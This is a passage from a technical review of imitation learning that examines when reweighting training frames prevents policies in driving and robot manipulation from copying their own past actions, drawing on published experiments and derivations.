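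In driving, measures based on the consequences of a planned path predict closed-loop performance better than distance from the expert's path does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested in both open and closed loop. Distance from the expert's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop score across seven systems, while a combined score for safety, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The collision figure was lower partly because nearly all the systems already avoided collisions in the open-loop test. One very cautious system ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score.

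The best evidence that open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained networks of one design on up to 447,000 hours of driving. As training computation increased, prediction error and closed-loop failures fell together. They argue that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared systems that differed in many ways. However, the Waymo team first adjusted each policy in closed-loop simulation so that all were about equally assertive. That adjustment may have removed some of the excessive caution that open-loop error does not measure.

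These results are compatible with the failure of validation loss in CARLA. A larger network trained on more data can improve on all kinds of frames, so its average error falls as its driving gets better. Changing the loss weights can reduce error on some frames while raising it on others, and the average error does not show whether the driving improved as a result.

### When to leave the frames unweighted

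Choosing a weight therefore takes many closed-loop trials. Reliably detecting an improvement from 33% to 43% takes about 370 independent episodes for each setting, before allowing for differences between training runs. Wen and colleagues ran 900 for each kind of policy in their main comparison. Running that many is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real machine. Cowling ran ten trials for most trained policies, so each success rate was uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

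Without such trials, unweighted imitation is the safer default, especially if ordinary frames require precision. A team could reuse the CARLA setting, and Wen and colleagues report that the same settings worked well in many of their experiments. But the HalfCheetah result shows that a reused setting can give disappointing results, and the team could not rely on validation loss to detect the problem.

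Weighting also helps little when the current observation is nearly complete. In CARLA with speed as an input, the single-frame policy drove about as well as the weighted history policy, and it needed neither a copycat predictor nor a search for a weight. This does not apply if the single-frame policy itself copies, as Codevilla and colleagues' policy did.

Finally, there may be no shortcut to correct if the expert changes its action often and unpredictably. A team can roughly check for this before any trials by comparing the copycat predictor's error with that of a single-frame policy on the same held-out frames. In CARLA, the copycat predictor's error was 1.60 in the units of the first table, while the single-frame policy's was 1.46 with speed and 4.99 without it. Copying was therefore nearly as accurate as the policy with speed and far more accurate than the policy without it. If the copycat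 predictor's error is many times higher than the single-frame policy's, copying is unlikely to be the easiest solution to learn, and equal weights are a reasonable choice.

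## When weights cannot remove the shortcut

Loss weights matter when a policy cannot predict every frame well, because they change which errors add most to the loss. If the policy already makes the best possible prediction for every observation, giving some observations more weight does not change its predictions. Those predictions may still rely on a shortcut, for instance when the expert reacted to something the policy cannot observe.

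Suppose a policy can choose its output for each observation $o$ independently. Let $C_\pi(o)$ be its average loss over the actions the expert took at $o$, and let $d(o)$ be a positive weight on that observation. Training minimizes

$$\sum_o d(o)\,C_\pi(o)$$

The output at $o$ affects only one term of this sum. Multiplying that term by 5 increases the loss from mistakes at $o$, but the same output still has the lowest loss.

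### A hidden cause and a misleading compass

Tagor and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a robot at a junction. An exposed route to the goal works only in calm weather, while a sheltered route works 75% of the time in any weather. Wind blows in a quarter of the recorded trips, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. The expert has no reason to prefer either route and takes whichever it is facing, which is the sheltered one in two thirds of trips.

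The imitator cannot observe which way the robot is facing. It has a compass, but wind makes the compass indicate the wrong route. In 120 typical trips the counts are:

| Route the compass indicates | Expert took the exposed route | Expert took the sheltered route |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 30 | 20 |
| Sheltered | 10 | 60 |

The imitator with the fewest errors follows the compass. Giving the trips in the top row a weight of 5 raises the counts there to 150 and 100, but the exposed route is still the better prediction.

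In the recorded weather, following the compass succeeds in 68.8% of trips, not far below the expert's 75%. If wind then blows in three quarters of trips, the imitator's success rate falls to 39.6% and the expert's to 58.3%. In wind, the compass indicates the exposed route whenever the robot faces the sheltered one, so the imitator often takes the exposed route when that route is certain to fail. An imitator without the compass would always predict the expert's more common choice, the sheltered route, and succeed in 75% of trips in either weather.

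Tagor and colleagues prove that no weighting of observations can correct this, because the compass-following policy has the lowest loss under every such weighting. This includes the weights found by methods that search for the worst case during training, such as DrilDICE. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DrilDICE for a different problem, described below.

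The same failure appeared in a larger simulation, where a four-legged robot walked through a maze in wind. Cloned policies never reached the goal when they received the compass reading. Without it, they succeeded in 77.9% of attempts, compared with 87.6% for the expert. For three other imitation methods, versions with and without the compass performed about equally well until the wind changed, so tests in the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

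A driving policy's own past actions can be a shortcut that weights cannot remove. The scripted expert in CARLA has access to the exact position of every pedestrian, including those the camera cannot see. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian behind a truck, the policy's best clue may be that the car has already begun to slow down. Continuing to brake is then the best prediction available on the recordings, so weights on observations would not discourage it.

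Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, describe a similar case in which a driver adjusts to the grip of the road, but the car's sensors measure that grip only roughly. They show that if the road conditions or the sensors later change, cloning can remain biased however much training data is used. Leaving out the rough measurements may not help either.

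### Weights that depend on the action

The proof applies when a weight multiplies the loss at an observation after averaging over the expert's actions there, so it does not cover weights based on action prediction error. The copycat predictor's error depends on the action the expert took, so two frames that look the same to the policy can have different weights. DrilDICE's formula also contains the action, but Tagor and colleagues show that its weights reduce to state weights because the loss they multiply is the same for every action at a given state.

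Action-dependent weights can therefore change the best output. Neither Tagor and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues derive by how much, but for squared error the calculation is short. The output $\pi(o)$ with the lowest weighted loss satisfies $\mathbb{E}[w(\pi(o)-a)\mid o]=0$, which gives

$$\pi^*(o)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[wa\mid o]}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid o]}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid o]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a\mid o)}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid o]}$$

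The covariance measures whether larger actions tend to have larger weights at that observation. If the weight does not depend on the action, the covariance is zero and the output is the ordinary average, as in the compass example.

Suppose a policy cannot tell apart 100 frames of a waiting car, and the expert sets off in one of them. With brake as 0 and throttle as 1, the best output depends on the weight $W$ of that frame:

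| Weight $W$ | Best output | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 0.048 | 2.1 seconds |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.2 seconds |

The last column is for a policy that runs at ten frames per second and uses the output as its probability of setting off at each frame.

The shift can correct inertia by counteracting the human driver's reaction delay. A driver might take 0.7 seconds to react to a green light, which leaves seven frames where the light is green and the driver is still braking, followed by one where the car sets off. If these eight frames look alike to the policy, its output is 0.125 without weighting and 0.42 when the last frame has a weight of 5.

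The same shift is dangerous if the light is red in the other 99 frames and the policy has not learned to recognize the signal. A larger weight then makes the car more likely to start moving at any moment, including while the light is red, because the policy still does not use the light to decide when to move.

Reweighting does not shift the policy's prediction when the policy's input determines the expert's action and the policy has learned the connection. Every frame with the same input then has the same action, so any weighted average of those actions is correct. The average steering angle also stays the same if the expert swerves left as often as right, and equally far, and both kinds of frame are given equally more weight.

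With the absolute error used in CARLA, the best output is a weighted median. A weight of 5 therefore changes the output only if the expert sets off in more than one sixth of similar frames, so the car in the 100-frame example would still wait.

The main driving results provide little evidence about premature starts, because running a red light is not in itself a failure in NoCrash. Running a red light is a failure in ToyCar, and weighting did no harm there. But single-frame policies also do well in ToyCar, so the state of the light is probably easy to observe.

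In the compass example, action-dependent weights could in principle remove the bias. If the sheltered trips in the top row had more than 1.5 times the weight of the exposed ones, the sheltered route would become the better prediction. But the copycat predictor could not supply these weights. Each trip has only one decision, so the predictor has no past actions to use, and because left and right turns are equally common, its error would be the same on every trip.

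### Networks that fit every training frame

The shift in the 100-frame example occurs only if the policy gives nearly the same output on all the frames. Two camera images are rarely identical, so a large enough network could tell the frames apart by irrelevant details and fit each one exactly. Every training error would then be zero, so the many different networks that fit the data this way would all have the same weighted loss, whatever the weights.

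The weights might still affect which of these networks training reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for linear models trained on squared error they do not. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.)

A model with three parameters and two training frames shows why. The ordinary frame has the input $(1,0,1)$ and the target 0, and the keyframe has the input $(0,1,1)$ and the target 3. The prediction is the sum of each input value times its parameter, and all three parameters start at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each input to the parameters. Only one such combination fits both frames:

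$$-1\times(1,0,1)+2\times(0,1,1)=(-1,2,1)$$

A weight of 5 on the keyframe makes the model fit that frame sooner, but the parameters end at the same values as without the weight. If the model instead has a single parameter and must predict the same number for both frames, it cannot fit both, and the weight changes its best prediction from 1.5 to 2.5.

The proof assumes the model has more parameters than examples, that no input is a combination of the others, and that the training error falls to zero. It also covers weights that change during training. Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to wide neural networks, where the difference between weighted and unweighted training vanishes as width grows. Regularization, which penalizes some solutions during training, can restore the effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

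Byrd and Lipton had earlier found the fading effect when they trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images the networks labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. With BERT, a language model that engineers usually fine-tune for only three or four passes, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

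A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the effect of the weights fades. In classification, the fading depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, and the boundary between classes ends up depending on the examples nearest to it, regardless of their weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights can still matter for a classifier that fits all its training data if the loss on correctly classified examples falls off more slowly. This does not carry over to the squared-error result, which rests on a different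 argument. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that how much regularization helps depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks memorized the rare examples in both the hair-color task and a bird-classification task, where the background of a photograph usually indicates the type of bird. The researchers trained all the bird models with more weight on birds against unusual backgrounds. The best small model misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group and 26.6% of its worst group of new images. Models that fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4% of their worst group of new images.

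Discarding common examples worked better for large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Drawing the rare examples more often would probably not have the same effect, because the network would still have to fit the same images. But *Thumb on the Scale* showed that discarding examples is not always safe.

The CARLA policies do not appear to have reached this regime. Their training losses stayed well above zero, and the weights clearly changed the results. The unweighted history policy with speed had not memorized the training keyframes, since its error on them was no lower than on held-out keyframes. The policies used ResNet-34, an image network that normally includes batch normalization, so the weights might have kept some effect even with longer training.

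The risk is greater when a large network makes many passes over few demonstrations. HalfCheetah, with only 1,000 samples, is the closest case in the 2021 experiments, but Wen and colleagues do not report its training error. Anyone using the method can check by comparing errors on training and held-out keyframes. If the training error is near zero and the held-out error is high, a larger weight is unlikely to help.

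### Wrong action labels

Incorrect labels are a problem for networks that do not fit every frame. Wen and colleagues warned that their method might give mislabeled frames more weight and produce a bad policy. They had not seen this happen and suggested studying it systematically. Their driving expert was a program with exact information, so its recordings probably contain few wrong labels. Human demonstrators and faulty sensors could produce many more.

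Suppose 1% of the actions in a recording are wrong, and all of them are among the 10% of frames with the highest scores. One keyframe in ten is then an error. Giving keyframes a weight of 5 raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 1% to 3.6%.

In the waiting-car example, a false throttle reading has the same effect as a real start: a weight of 5 raises the policy's output from 0.010 to 0.048. A single false reading can also cause two frames to get extra weight. If the predictor has learned to repeat the last action, it fails to predict the false reading and then wrongly predicts that it will continue. The second frame has a correct label, so the extra weight there does less harm.

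Softmax weights can make the problem worse because they grow with the error. If the formula divides errors by a temperature of 0.2, a false reading with an error of 1 gets about 148 times the weight of a perfectly predicted frame. A moderate real change in the controls, with an error of 0.09, gets only 1.6 times the weight.

Capping the weights would limit the damage from wrong labels. Training with absolute error also helps because it fits the weighted median, which one wrong label among 100 similar frames does not change unless its weight exceeds 99.

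Cleaning the data is harder than usual because a common approach, discarding examples that a model predicts badly, would also remove the real keyframes if it used the copycat predictor's errors. A safer check would use a second model that receives the images and has trained on other drives. It should predict a real reaction to a traffic light much better than a sensor fault. It would still predict reactions to things outside the camera's view badly, so someone would have to inspect the frames with high error to separate these reactions from faults.

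Byrd and Lipton also tested the weights after flipping 5% of the labels in each class. The weights still had surprisingly little effect on the share of images assigned to each class, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Researchers disagree about whether copying is a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion, while Spencer and colleagues attribute it to covariate shift, in which the inputs change after training but the right answer for each input stays the same. In driving, the shift arises because the policy's own actions affect its later inputs.

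Their objection rests on the definition of confounding. An observation $o$ and an action $a$ are confounded if

$$P(a\mid \mathrm{do}(o))\neq P(a\mid o)$$

The left side describes what the expert would do if an experimenter set the observation by hand. The two sides differ in the compass example because the compass reading predicts the expert's route, but turning the needle by hand would not change that route. Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, where the policy had access to the previous state and action.

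They also question how hard the usual tests are. With 25 expert demonstrations, their cloned policies scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah and 5,349 on Walker2D, compared with 4,487 and 5,496 for the expert. They report that better optimization and different networks also improved cloning in experiments where it had previously done badly. However, these tasks included the simulator's velocity readings, so the results do not show that plain cloning would succeed from images or incomplete readings.

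The argument that enough data solves the problem holds only if the recordings cover every situation. A scripted expert sets off as soon as the light turns green, so its recordings may contain no frames of a car that has stood still at a green light for several seconds. A policy that misses the change to green ends up in this situation. More recordings of the same expert would not add such frames, and loss weights cannot help because there are no frames to weight.

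Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would harm a policy even with unlimited data. Tagor and colleagues treat misleading inputs and drift from the recorded paths as separate problems, and show that solving one leaves the other. In their larger maze, cloned policies without the compass had no misleading input, but they succeeded in 39.8% of attempts, compared with 55.9% for the expert. Small errors took the robot away from the recorded paths, and it could not recover.

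The two explanations therefore fit different failures. Covariate shift explains why a car stays stopped at a visible green light, since nothing about the expert's decision is hidden. A hidden cause better explains failures where the expert brakes for a pedestrian the camera cannot see. CARLA recordings probably contain both kinds of case, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes to copying.

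### Weighting the states a policy will reach

If feedback is the main problem, the frames that need more weight are those that resemble the situations the policy will reach on its own. Spencer and colleagues propose to weight each state $s$ by

$$w(s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the frequencies with which the policy and the expert visit the state. If a car waiting beside a green light makes up 0.1% of the expert's frames but 5% of the policy's, those frames get a weight of 50. The copycat predictor would give most of them no extra weight.

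This works only if the expert visits every state the policy will reach. Suppose the ratio never exceeds $C$ and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total task loss. If plain cloning has an average error rate of $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, its task loss can exceed the expert's by up to $TCu\epsilon$. With exact weights, and $\epsilon$ measured on the weighted data instead, the bound falls to $Tu\epsilon$. The frequencies $\rho_\pi$ depend on the policy being trained, so the method has to run the policy in a simulator and update the weights repeatedly. Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate a gain over plain cloning because the standard tests were too easy.

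DrilDICE needs no simulator. Seo and colleagues designed it for recordings in which the expert's actions are right but some states appear too often or too rarely, for example because a camera recorded more often in one room than in another. The true frequencies are unknown, so the method trains the policy against the most damaging frequencies $d$ that are still plausible:

$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[C_\pi(s)]-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

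$C_\pi(s)$ is the policy's error at state $s$, and $D_f$ measures how far $d$ is from the recorded frequencies $d_D$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps $d$ closer to $d_D$.

Without further limits, the worst case could put nearly all the weight on a few states. DrilDICE therefore requires $d$ to be a set of frequencies that some policy could produce. Each visit to a state must come either from starting there or from arriving from another state, a condition known as the Bellman flow constraint. To enforce it, the method learns a number $\nu(s)$ for each state and computes

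$$e=C_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. In the version for continuous control, the weight is

$$w=\max\left(0,\;1+\tanh^{-1}(2e/\alpha)\right)$$

A state with $e=0$ has weight 1. The weight is about 1.55 at $e=\alpha/4$ and zero when $e$ is below about $-0.38\alpha$. Training alternates between updating $\nu$ and updating the policy on the weighted loss.

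In a small grid world with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the recording from 8.9% to 40%. Plain cloning then scored 88.5 and DrilDICE scored 95.0, on a scale where the expert scores 100. In the worst quarter of episodes, plain cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE scored 80.2. Seo and colleagues also changed how often samples appeared in Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah data, based on state, action or time step. DrilDICE had the highest average score in 28 of those 30 settings.

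These gains are compatible with the proof that DrilDICE cannot correct the compass, because Seo and colleagues deliberately avoided tasks where a policy could easily reduce its error to zero in every state. In the grid world, they used models too simple to avoid every error, so the weights could determine where the errors occurred. They also assumed that the expert's actions were correct and left noisy demonstrations for later work.

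Nobody has tested DrilDICE on copying from observation histories. A copycat policy makes its errors on keyframes, so DrilDICE's worst-case frequencies would probably be higher for those frames. Under the flow constraint, more visits to the moment the car sets off require more visits to the waiting frames before it. DrilDICE might therefore raise the weights of some waiting frames that the copycat predictor leaves at 1, but it could not add the missing frames of a car that has failed to start.

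## Weighting and selecting frames in robot manipulation

Robot arm demonstrations are unbalanced in much the same way as driving recordings. For most of a recording, the arm moves smoothly toward an object, holds it, or carries it. Lining up the gripper, closing it and releasing the object take only a few frames, but they usually decide whether the task succeeds. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *FrameSkip*, report that trained policies handle the approach and the return fairly reliably and fail much more often at alignment, grasping and release. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision*, also found that failures cluster around the moments when the gripper opens or closes.

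The policies in this work are mostly vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *BPP* notes that most of the best-performing robot policies receive only the current observation. Without a history, a policy has fewer clues to its own past actions, so copying them is a less obvious danger than it was in CARLA. Researchers weight frames here mainly because a mistake during a grasp matters more than a mistake on the way to it.

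### Extra weight around pauses

*KEMO* (Zeng, Ye et al., 2026) trains a two-armed robot on tasks that require memory. In one task, Cover Blocks, the robot puts cups over three blocks from left to right and then removes the cups in reverse order. When only the left and middle blocks are covered, the next step depends on whether the robot is covering or uncovering, which the current image does not show. *KEMO* therefore gives the policy stored images of earlier events and uses the same events to weight the training loss.

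Their detector looks for moments when the arms slow down. It gives each frame the score

$$S_t=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta_t}$$

where $\bar\delta_t$ is the average joint movement over the last 10 to 40 frames, depending on the task. Each local peak in the score is a candidate. A pretrained image network then compares the candidate with the last accepted keyframe and rejects it if the scene looks almost the same, which removes pauses in which nothing happened. A minimum gap between keyframes prevents repeated detections of one event.

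With keyframes at times $k_i$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } \min_i|t-k_i|\le 3\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is a flow-matching loss. Training mixes random noise into the recorded actions for the next 50 steps, and the policy predicts the direction from the noise back to those actions. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

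Each keyframe gives extra weight to seven frames. A Cover Blocks demonstration has about 1,480 frames and six stages. If the detector finds one keyframe per stage, 42 frames, or 2.8% of the recording, carry 19% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about half the number of frames. The score averages over past frames, so it should peak toward the end of a pause. Because each frame's loss covers the next 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, the extra weight probably falls mostly on the movement that follows the pause.

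### What twelve trials can show

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the weights only on the Cover Blocks task. The full method succeeded in 9 of 12 trials and completed an average of 5.25 of the six stages. Without the weights, it succeeded in 3 of 12 trials and completed an average of 2.5 stages.

With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 47% to 91% with weights and from 9% to 53% without. These intervals overlap, but *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) points out that overlap does not rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of about 0.04, though it would be about 0.10 if one of the nine successes had been a failure. The weights probably helped on this task, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 10 to 73 percentage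 points.

These figures also leave out the variation between training runs, which was large in CARLA. Zeng and colleagues give one result for each version and report no repeated training. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting even a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs of trials. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

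The ablation has no control that gives the same weights to randomly chosen frames, so the gain could have come from the detected events or from uneven weights in general. The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights either, because the baseline lacks both memory and weights. Over six tasks, the full method succeeded in 37 of 72 trials, compared with 20 of 72 for the same base model without these additions. Nine of the 17 extra successes came from the Cover Blocks task.

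### Keeping a fifth of the frames

FrameSkip changes which frames the policy trains on and leaves the loss alone. Yu and colleagues score each frame on three quantities, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within a recording:

- Action change is $\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|$ plus a small term for how much the next three actions vary. It has a weight of 0.6 in the score.
- Visual change is $\|v_t-v_{t-1}\|/(\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|+\epsilon)$, where $v_t$ is a list of image features and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It is high when the scene changes a lot although the action hardly does, and has a weight of 0.2.
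- Task progress, also with a weight of 0.2, is high at the points in a recording where alignment, grasping and release tend to happen. Yu and colleagues estimated these points from annotations on 5% of the recordings.

The method then multiplies each frame's score by a factor that depends on how much the gripper's state changes, and keeps the top 20% of frames. The selection always includes the first and last frames, the gripper transitions, and the frames with the largest 10% of action changes. Training starts on all frames, then alternates between five minibatches from the selected frames and one from the full recording.

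If all the selected frames gained equally, this schedule would draw each of them 26 times as often as a discarded one. The ratio in CARLA was 5 to 1. A steeper ratio may work for robot arms because neighboring frames are nearly duplicates, so a fifth of the frames can still cover most of the movement.

However, the selected frames do not gain weight equally. The program still picks a random time step from the whole recording, and if that frame was not selected, it moves forward to the next selected one. If the selection contains frames 10, 50, 51 and 52, the program uses frame 50 whenever it picks any of the 40 frames from 11 to 50, but uses frames 51 and 52 only when it picks them directly. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to the first selected frame after a long smooth stretch. An optional rule limits this effect by filling unusually large gaps.

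### How much the choice of frames matters

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated benchmarks: RoboCasa-GR1, with 24 tasks for a two-handed robot; SimplerEnv, with four tasks for a single arm; and LIBERO, with four groups of single-arm tasks. All policies used the same network and training recipe. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Training frames | RoboCasa-GR1 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO | Average |
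|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 47.80 | 55.20 | 96.50 | 66.50 |
| Random selection | 47.67 | 56.51 | 96.30 | 66.83 |
| Action change only | 54.25 | 57.29 | 97.05 | 69.53 |
| Action and visual change | 58.75 | 65.08 | 97.15 | 73.66 |
| Action, visual change and progress | 59.00 | 67.33 | 97.20 | 74.51 |
| Full method | 59.50 | 71.55 | 97.40 | 76.15 |

Training on randomly selected frames worked about as well as training on all of them. Most of the frames were evidently redundant, but discarding them did not by itself improve performance, so the improvement must come from which frames are kept. Zimmerlin and colleagues' driving experiment lacked this random-selection control.

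Action change alone accounts for 2.7 points of the full method's 9.3-point gain over random selection. Its share of the gain ranges from more than half on RoboCasa-GR1 to about a twentieth on SimplerEnv. Adding visual change contributes another 4.1 points, more than any other step.

The smaller gains are less certain. On RoboCasa-GR1, Yu and colleagues also varied the share of frames they kept. Success was 59.50% with 30% of the frames, 56.75% with 40% and 59.75% with 50%. A real effect would be unlikely to dip and recover like this, so differences of up to about three points may be noise, including the average gains from task progress (0.9 points) and the gripper rules (1.6 points). The overall gain on RoboCasa-GR1 is much more certain, since every share from 10% to 60% beat full training by at least seven points.

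The average also depends heavily on one task. SimplerEnv supplies more than half of the improvement over full training, and most of that comes from putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 54.2% to 95.8%. This task adds about 3.5 points to the three-benchmark average. LIBERO had little room for improvement, and *Physical AI* cites an audit which found that many reported gains on that benchmark lack statistical significance. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since reached 99.3% on LIBERO and 81.5% on SimplerEnv in *PDRVLA*, with a different model and a much larger training dataset.

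### Task-critical frames and frames where copying fails

KEMO and FrameSkip use scores that mark moments the researchers judged important for the task, and neither method trains a copycat predictor. Action prediction error instead marks moments when past actions predict the next one poorly. These are often the same moments. For example, when a gripper closes after being open for five seconds, a copycat predictor will probably miss the change, giving that frame a high error, and FrameSkip also keeps the frame.

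A copycat predictor's error can be low at an important moment if the action stays the same. Suppose an arm pushes a drawer at constant speed and the drawer begins to move. The copycat predictor gets the action right, so Wen and colleagues' method would give this frame no extra weight. FrameSkip's visual-change score is high there because the scene changes while the action does not. The copycat predictor's error can also be high at an unimportant moment, such as when a demonstrator's hand jerks in mid-air and nothing in the task depends on the movement.

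The ablation suggests that frames like the drawer example matter. Adding the visual-change score brought the largest gain, even though that score divides by the action change and so favors frames that copying would handle well. If FrameSkip worked mainly by penalizing copying, action change should have brought the largest gain. This argument is only indirect, because a copycat predictor can extrapolate some large action changes.

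Neither KEMO nor FrameSkip tests for copying, for instance by comparing how predictable the policy's and the expert's actions are, so their gains do not show that a copying shortcut was present or that weighting removed it. Copying may not have been a problem in the first place, because both use flow matching, which generates actions from noise much as diffusion policies do, and Torne and colleagues found no sign of copying in diffusion policies.

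A simpler explanation is that the policies could not fit every frame equally well, and the extra emphasis moved their errors to frames where errors do less harm. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that a wrong action at a transition spoils all the later stages. To separate the two explanations, someone could train a policy on 20% of the frames, selected by a copycat predictor's error, and compare it with FrameSkip's policy, measuring copying in both.

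### When keyframes appear too often

Some robot policies predict only the next key pose, such as the position for a grasp, and leave the path to a motion planner. *TGM-VLA* (Pu, Jiang and Yang, 2026) studied how earlier methods of this type built their training data. Those methods took an observation at regular intervals and, each time, added all the later keyframes of the demonstration again.

This favors the end of the task. If a demonstration has keyframes at frames 25, 50 and 75 and the program takes an observation every 10 frames starting at frame 0, the keyframes appear in the training data three, five and eight times respectively. Pu and colleagues argue that policies trained this way prioritize later actions over early ones. The duplicates also take up storage.

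Removing the duplicates at first made the policies worse. On simple tasks, success during training reached 100% and then fell to between 60% and 70%. On complex tasks it stayed near zero. Faulty examples among the ordinary observations had more influence once the duplicates no longer diluted them. Many were taken just before a keyframe, where the target pose was almost the same as the current one. A policy trained on enough of these learned to stay nearly still. This failure looks like inertia in driving, but it came from the choice of training examples.

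Pu and colleagues then discarded observations too close to their target, which raised success on simple tasks from 60% to a stable 100%. For other tasks they moved or added keyframes. Together, the changes cut the stored data from 411 to 62 gigabytes and training time from 120 to 24 hours. The final system averaged 90.5% on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 86.8% for an earlier system that used the old sampling. But the final system also included new image processing and data augmentation, and no ablation isolates the effect of the sampling, so the harm from oversampling is not precisely known.

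The same risk applies to loss weights, so a team that changes them should check which frames gain influence, including ordinary ones.

### Keyframes as an extra training target

Xu and colleagues use keyframes without changing the weight or frequency of any frame. They define a keyframe as a frame where a gripper opens or closes, and add the last frame of the demonstration. At every time step, the policy has to predict the robot's joint positions at the next keyframe as well as its usual actions. It also has to classify the current frame as free movement or as contact with an object, with a margin of 25 frames around each period when a gripper is closed. The total loss is

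$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+0.01\,L_{\text{stage}}+0.01\,L_{\text{keyframe}}$$

The two extra predictions only shape what the network learns, and the robot does not use them when it acts. Every frame keeps its full share of the action loss, so keyframes and ordinary frames do not trade off directly as they do in CARLA.

On ten simulated two-arm tasks with 100 episodes each, average success rose from 52.4% to 59.8%, with an improvement on every task. On a real arm, over four tasks with ten trials each, it rose from 40.0% to 62.5% (16 to 25 successes), a borderline difference. Xu and colleagues say the method helps more on longer tasks. The real-robot results fit this, but in simulation the average gain was nearly the same on tasks with two keyframes (7.5 points) and tasks with more (7.25 points).

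The choice of target seems to matter. On four of the simulated tasks, the full method averaged 58.5% and the base model 47.8%. When Xu and colleagues replaced the next keyframe with the position 50 steps ahead, the full method's average fell to 50.0%. The policy already predicts its next 50 actions, so that target adds little, whereas the next grasp or release may be much further away.

Extra targets can also do harm. In *BPP*, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password from memory, using a history of observations. Training it to also predict how many buttons it had pressed made its count more accurate on new expert recordings. But on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The policy can get the button count only from the history, where it can also pick up misleading clues. The targets that Xu and colleagues chose may have been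 safer because they depend mostly on what the cameras currently show.

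## Comparison with other ways to prevent copying

Sample reweighting changes only how much each frame counts in the loss. Other ways to prevent copying change the policy's inputs, its prediction targets, or the situations that the training data covers.

### How the other methods work

The most direct way to prevent copying is to withhold inputs that reveal past actions. In driving, a policy that receives a single frame and no speed reading has little to copy, but it also can't infer how fast the car is going.

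Random dropping keeps the history but hides parts of it during training, so the policy has to learn to act without them. Bansal and colleagues blanked out the car's whole trail in half of their training examples. In the later CARLA comparisons, Wen and colleagues applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the past images. If each of the six past images drops out independently, all six disappear in only one example in 64. In that case, the policy can nearly always infer its past actions from the remaining images, so this remedy is weaker than blanking out the whole trail.

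Adversarial removal, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020, is designed to remove the previous action from the policy's internal features. A second network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from those features, while the policy learns to predict the next action and make the adversary fail. The previous and next actions are usually almost the same, so removing everything about the previous one would also remove information needed to predict the next. The method therefore targets only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already reveal.

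Chuang and colleagues split the network into two streams. The memory stream receives the whole history and learns to predict the change of action, $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$. The policy stream receives the current image and the memory stream's features $m_t$, and predicts the action itself. A stop-gradient between the streams keeps the policy's loss from changing the memory stream, so that loss cannot train the memory stream to record past actions.

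Their aim is for $m_t$ to contain as much as possible about the next action that the previous action does not already reveal. The conditional mutual information $I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})$ measures this. Write $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. Once $a_{t-1}$ is known, $a_t$ and $r_t$ contain the same information, so

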